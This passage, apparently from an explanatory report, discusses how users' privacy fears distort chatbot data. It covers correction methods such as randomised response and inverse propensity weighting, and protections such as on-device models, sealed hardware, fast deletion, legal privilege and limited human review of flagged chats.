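The correction doubles any error that enters after the flip. If some people answer untruthfully before the flip, lowering the share from the true 20% to 15%, the method estimates 15%. If something lowers the recorded share by five points after the flip, the estimate falls by ten points. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a more general version for preference labels, in which an adversary does more damage by tampering with labels after the flips than before them.

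If software flips the labels automatically, raters don't need to follow instructions, but they still need to trust that the flipping happens. A rater who doubts it will choose the guarded answer, and the developer will end up with an accurate estimate of guarded choices rather than of raters' actual views.

### Weighting the conversations that remain

If people answer honestly but keep some conversations out of the dataset, the developer can try to give more weight to those that remain. In the earlier example, users let the developer keep 40% of 100 sensitive conversations and 90% of 900 others, so the sensitive share appeared to be 4.7% instead of 10%.

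Inverse propensity weighting divides each conversation by its chance of entering the dataset. A sensitive conversation then counts as 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 conversations, and any other as 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11:

*sensitive share = (40 × 2.5) / (40 × 2.5 + 810 × 1.11) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%*

The result is only as accurate as the propensities. A developer who guessed that users had let it keep 60% of the sensitive conversations would get 6.9%. A notice experiment could improve the guess by showing how much more often people delete chats on some subjects than on others.

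Weighting can't restore a kind of conversation that never enters the dataset. Suppose 60 of the 100 sensitive conversations were about drinking and 40 about criminal charges, and that users let the developer keep 40 of those about drinking and none about charges. The developer can't calculate a weight for the conversations about charges, because it would have to divide by a propensity of zero. If it gives every sensitive conversation it kept the average weight of 2.5, it will get the right total of 100 but wrongly conclude that all of them were about drinking.

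Weighting can't repair altered answers either. If 20 of the 40 remaining users wrote "a glass at weekends" when they drank most nights, those 20 false answers will count as 50 in the weighted data.

Weighting can work poorly even when people are honest. Wang and colleagues tested it against their own method on reward models trained on simulated implicit feedback. Compared with making no correction, weighting raised the share of variation in the real ratings that the model explained from 55% to 59% on one dataset, left it at about 15% on another, and lowered it from 12% to 6% on a third. They attribute the weakness of such methods partly to treating every answer a user didn't copy as one the user disliked. Their own method avoids this, but it assumes that people copy only answers they approve of, and someone may copy an answer because a manager is watching.

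### Changing who can see the conversation

Developers could also give people less reason to hold back. Each of the main proposals removes some observers and leaves others:

| Measure | Who can no longer read the chat | Who still might |
|---|---|---|
| Software compiles the usage statistics | Staff who study usage | Safety reviewers, courts |
| The model runs on the user's own device | The developer | Anyone who gets hold of the device |
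| The model runs on sealed hardware | The developer's staff | Anyone who gets hold of the user's own copy |
| The developer deletes chats quickly | Anyone who asks after deletion | Reviewers before deletion, courts that order preservation |
| The law makes chats privileged | Opponents and prosecutors in court | The developer's staff, an employer who runs the account |

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes combining several of these measures in a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The developer would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in defined exceptional cases that auditors could check. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a user's medical history between conversations, in a separate store that the user could inspect and delete.

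Christakis points out that hardware designed to hide users' data from the AI provider exists. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep the data. Meta has described a similar system for WhatsApp, which relies on protected areas of a processor that are meant to prevent Meta from reading messages.

But the driver can't inspect a server. For him, sealed hardware and an ordinary privacy policy are both promises from a company, and he may trust them equally. Independent certification could help if he has heard of the certifier. Privacy is easier to believe in if the model runs on his own phone, since he can switch off the internet connection and see that it still works. That wouldn't protect him from someone who takes the phone, which is how police or opponents obtained the transcripts in many of the court cases the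 Washington Post found.

Statistics that software such as Anthropic's Clio compiles without human readers depend on trust in the same way. A developer could reduce the trust required by combining local processing with randomised response. Each phone could check whether its owner had asked about health that month, then send a yes or no, randomly flipping the answer a quarter of the time. With a million phones, the typical error in the estimated share of owners who had asked would be about a tenth of a percentage point. If the phones answered every month, though, the developer would gradually learn more about each owner, as it does about a rater who supplies many labels.

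Faster deletion may reduce people's actual risk more than it changes what they type. Most participants in the UK survey by Malki and colleagues already believed that deletion was immediate and permanent, so a company that started deleting chats that way would only be doing what they assumed it did. The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats shows that a company can't promise to delete everything on schedule.

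Legal privilege would deal with the fear that *Heppner* raises, but only for people who know about both the ruling and the change in the law. It would do nothing about reviewers. Christakis notes that industry leaders have suggested an "AI privilege", and argues that a company can't credibly ask courts to stay out of conversations that it reads, trains on or uses for advertising. Privilege can also harm other people by shielding chats that are evidence of a crime. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether it covered the Florida man who described harming his ex-girlfriend.

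### Do assurances make people more candid?

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality for decades, and the effects are small. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of the experiments, found no support for the idea that stronger assurances generally improve people's response to surveys, though they helped slightly when the questions were sensitive.

Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found in 1992 that people became more apprehensive about providing data when they received a highly elaborate promise of confidentiality. A likely reason is that people judge the danger by the size of the precautions. Reminding respondents of the promise halfway through a survey can also lead more of them to skip questions.

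This suggests that a chatbot should show a short privacy notice once. A banner that describes encryption, audits and deletion schedules might make users wonder what they are about to reveal. Only four in ten people in the UK survey had ever considered that staff might read their chats, so a prominent promise that staff won't read them would give many of the others the idea. A separate mode for sensitive subjects could have a similar effect by suggesting that ordinary chats aren't safe.

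These are inferences from surveys, where people decide whether to do a stranger a favour. A chatbot user wants an answer and may pay less attention to any notice. The developer could test whether the notice's length matters to these users by adding two more groups to the notice experiment. Both would get the same protection, but one would be shown a single sentence about it and the other a full page.

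Even an assurance that works may not improve the training data, because that data would exclude sealed chats, as it does temporary ones. If the driver trusts Sealed Mode, he may mention his drinking and get a better answer, which is reason enough to offer it. But the ordinary data could then contain even fewer frank questions about drinking, because people who used to ask them in ordinary chats would ask them in Sealed Mode instead. The developer could ask users to donate a sealed chat when it ends, but would again hear mostly from people with little to hide.

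### The need to review some chats

A developer that reads no conversations can't tell whether people are using its model to plan a fraud or an attack, or whether the model is giving dangerous advice to someone in distress. Software can look for these cases, but when they are rare, most of the conversations it flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are dangerous, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 conversations, and only 90 of them, or about 8%, will be dangerous.

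If no person can read the flagged chats, the company must either act on accusations that are wrong 92% of the time or ignore them. Reviewers who read only the flagged chats will see about one conversation in 900 and can clear most of the people involved. Christakis's proposal allows exceptions of this kind, and he recommends telling users, where feasible, when a conversation has gone to a reviewer.

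The people who are still observed are the ones with most reason to fear it. Someone who writes about suicide or drink-driving is more likely than someone who wants a recipe to trigger a check, and more likely to hold back if he expects one. A driver might decide not to ask whether he is fit to drive the morning after drinking, even though an honest answer could have kept him off the road.

Telling users how rarely humans review chats might reassure some of them. Users now have to guess whether reviewers read one chat in ten or one in a million. A developer knows its own rate and could test whether people write more freely when told what it is.
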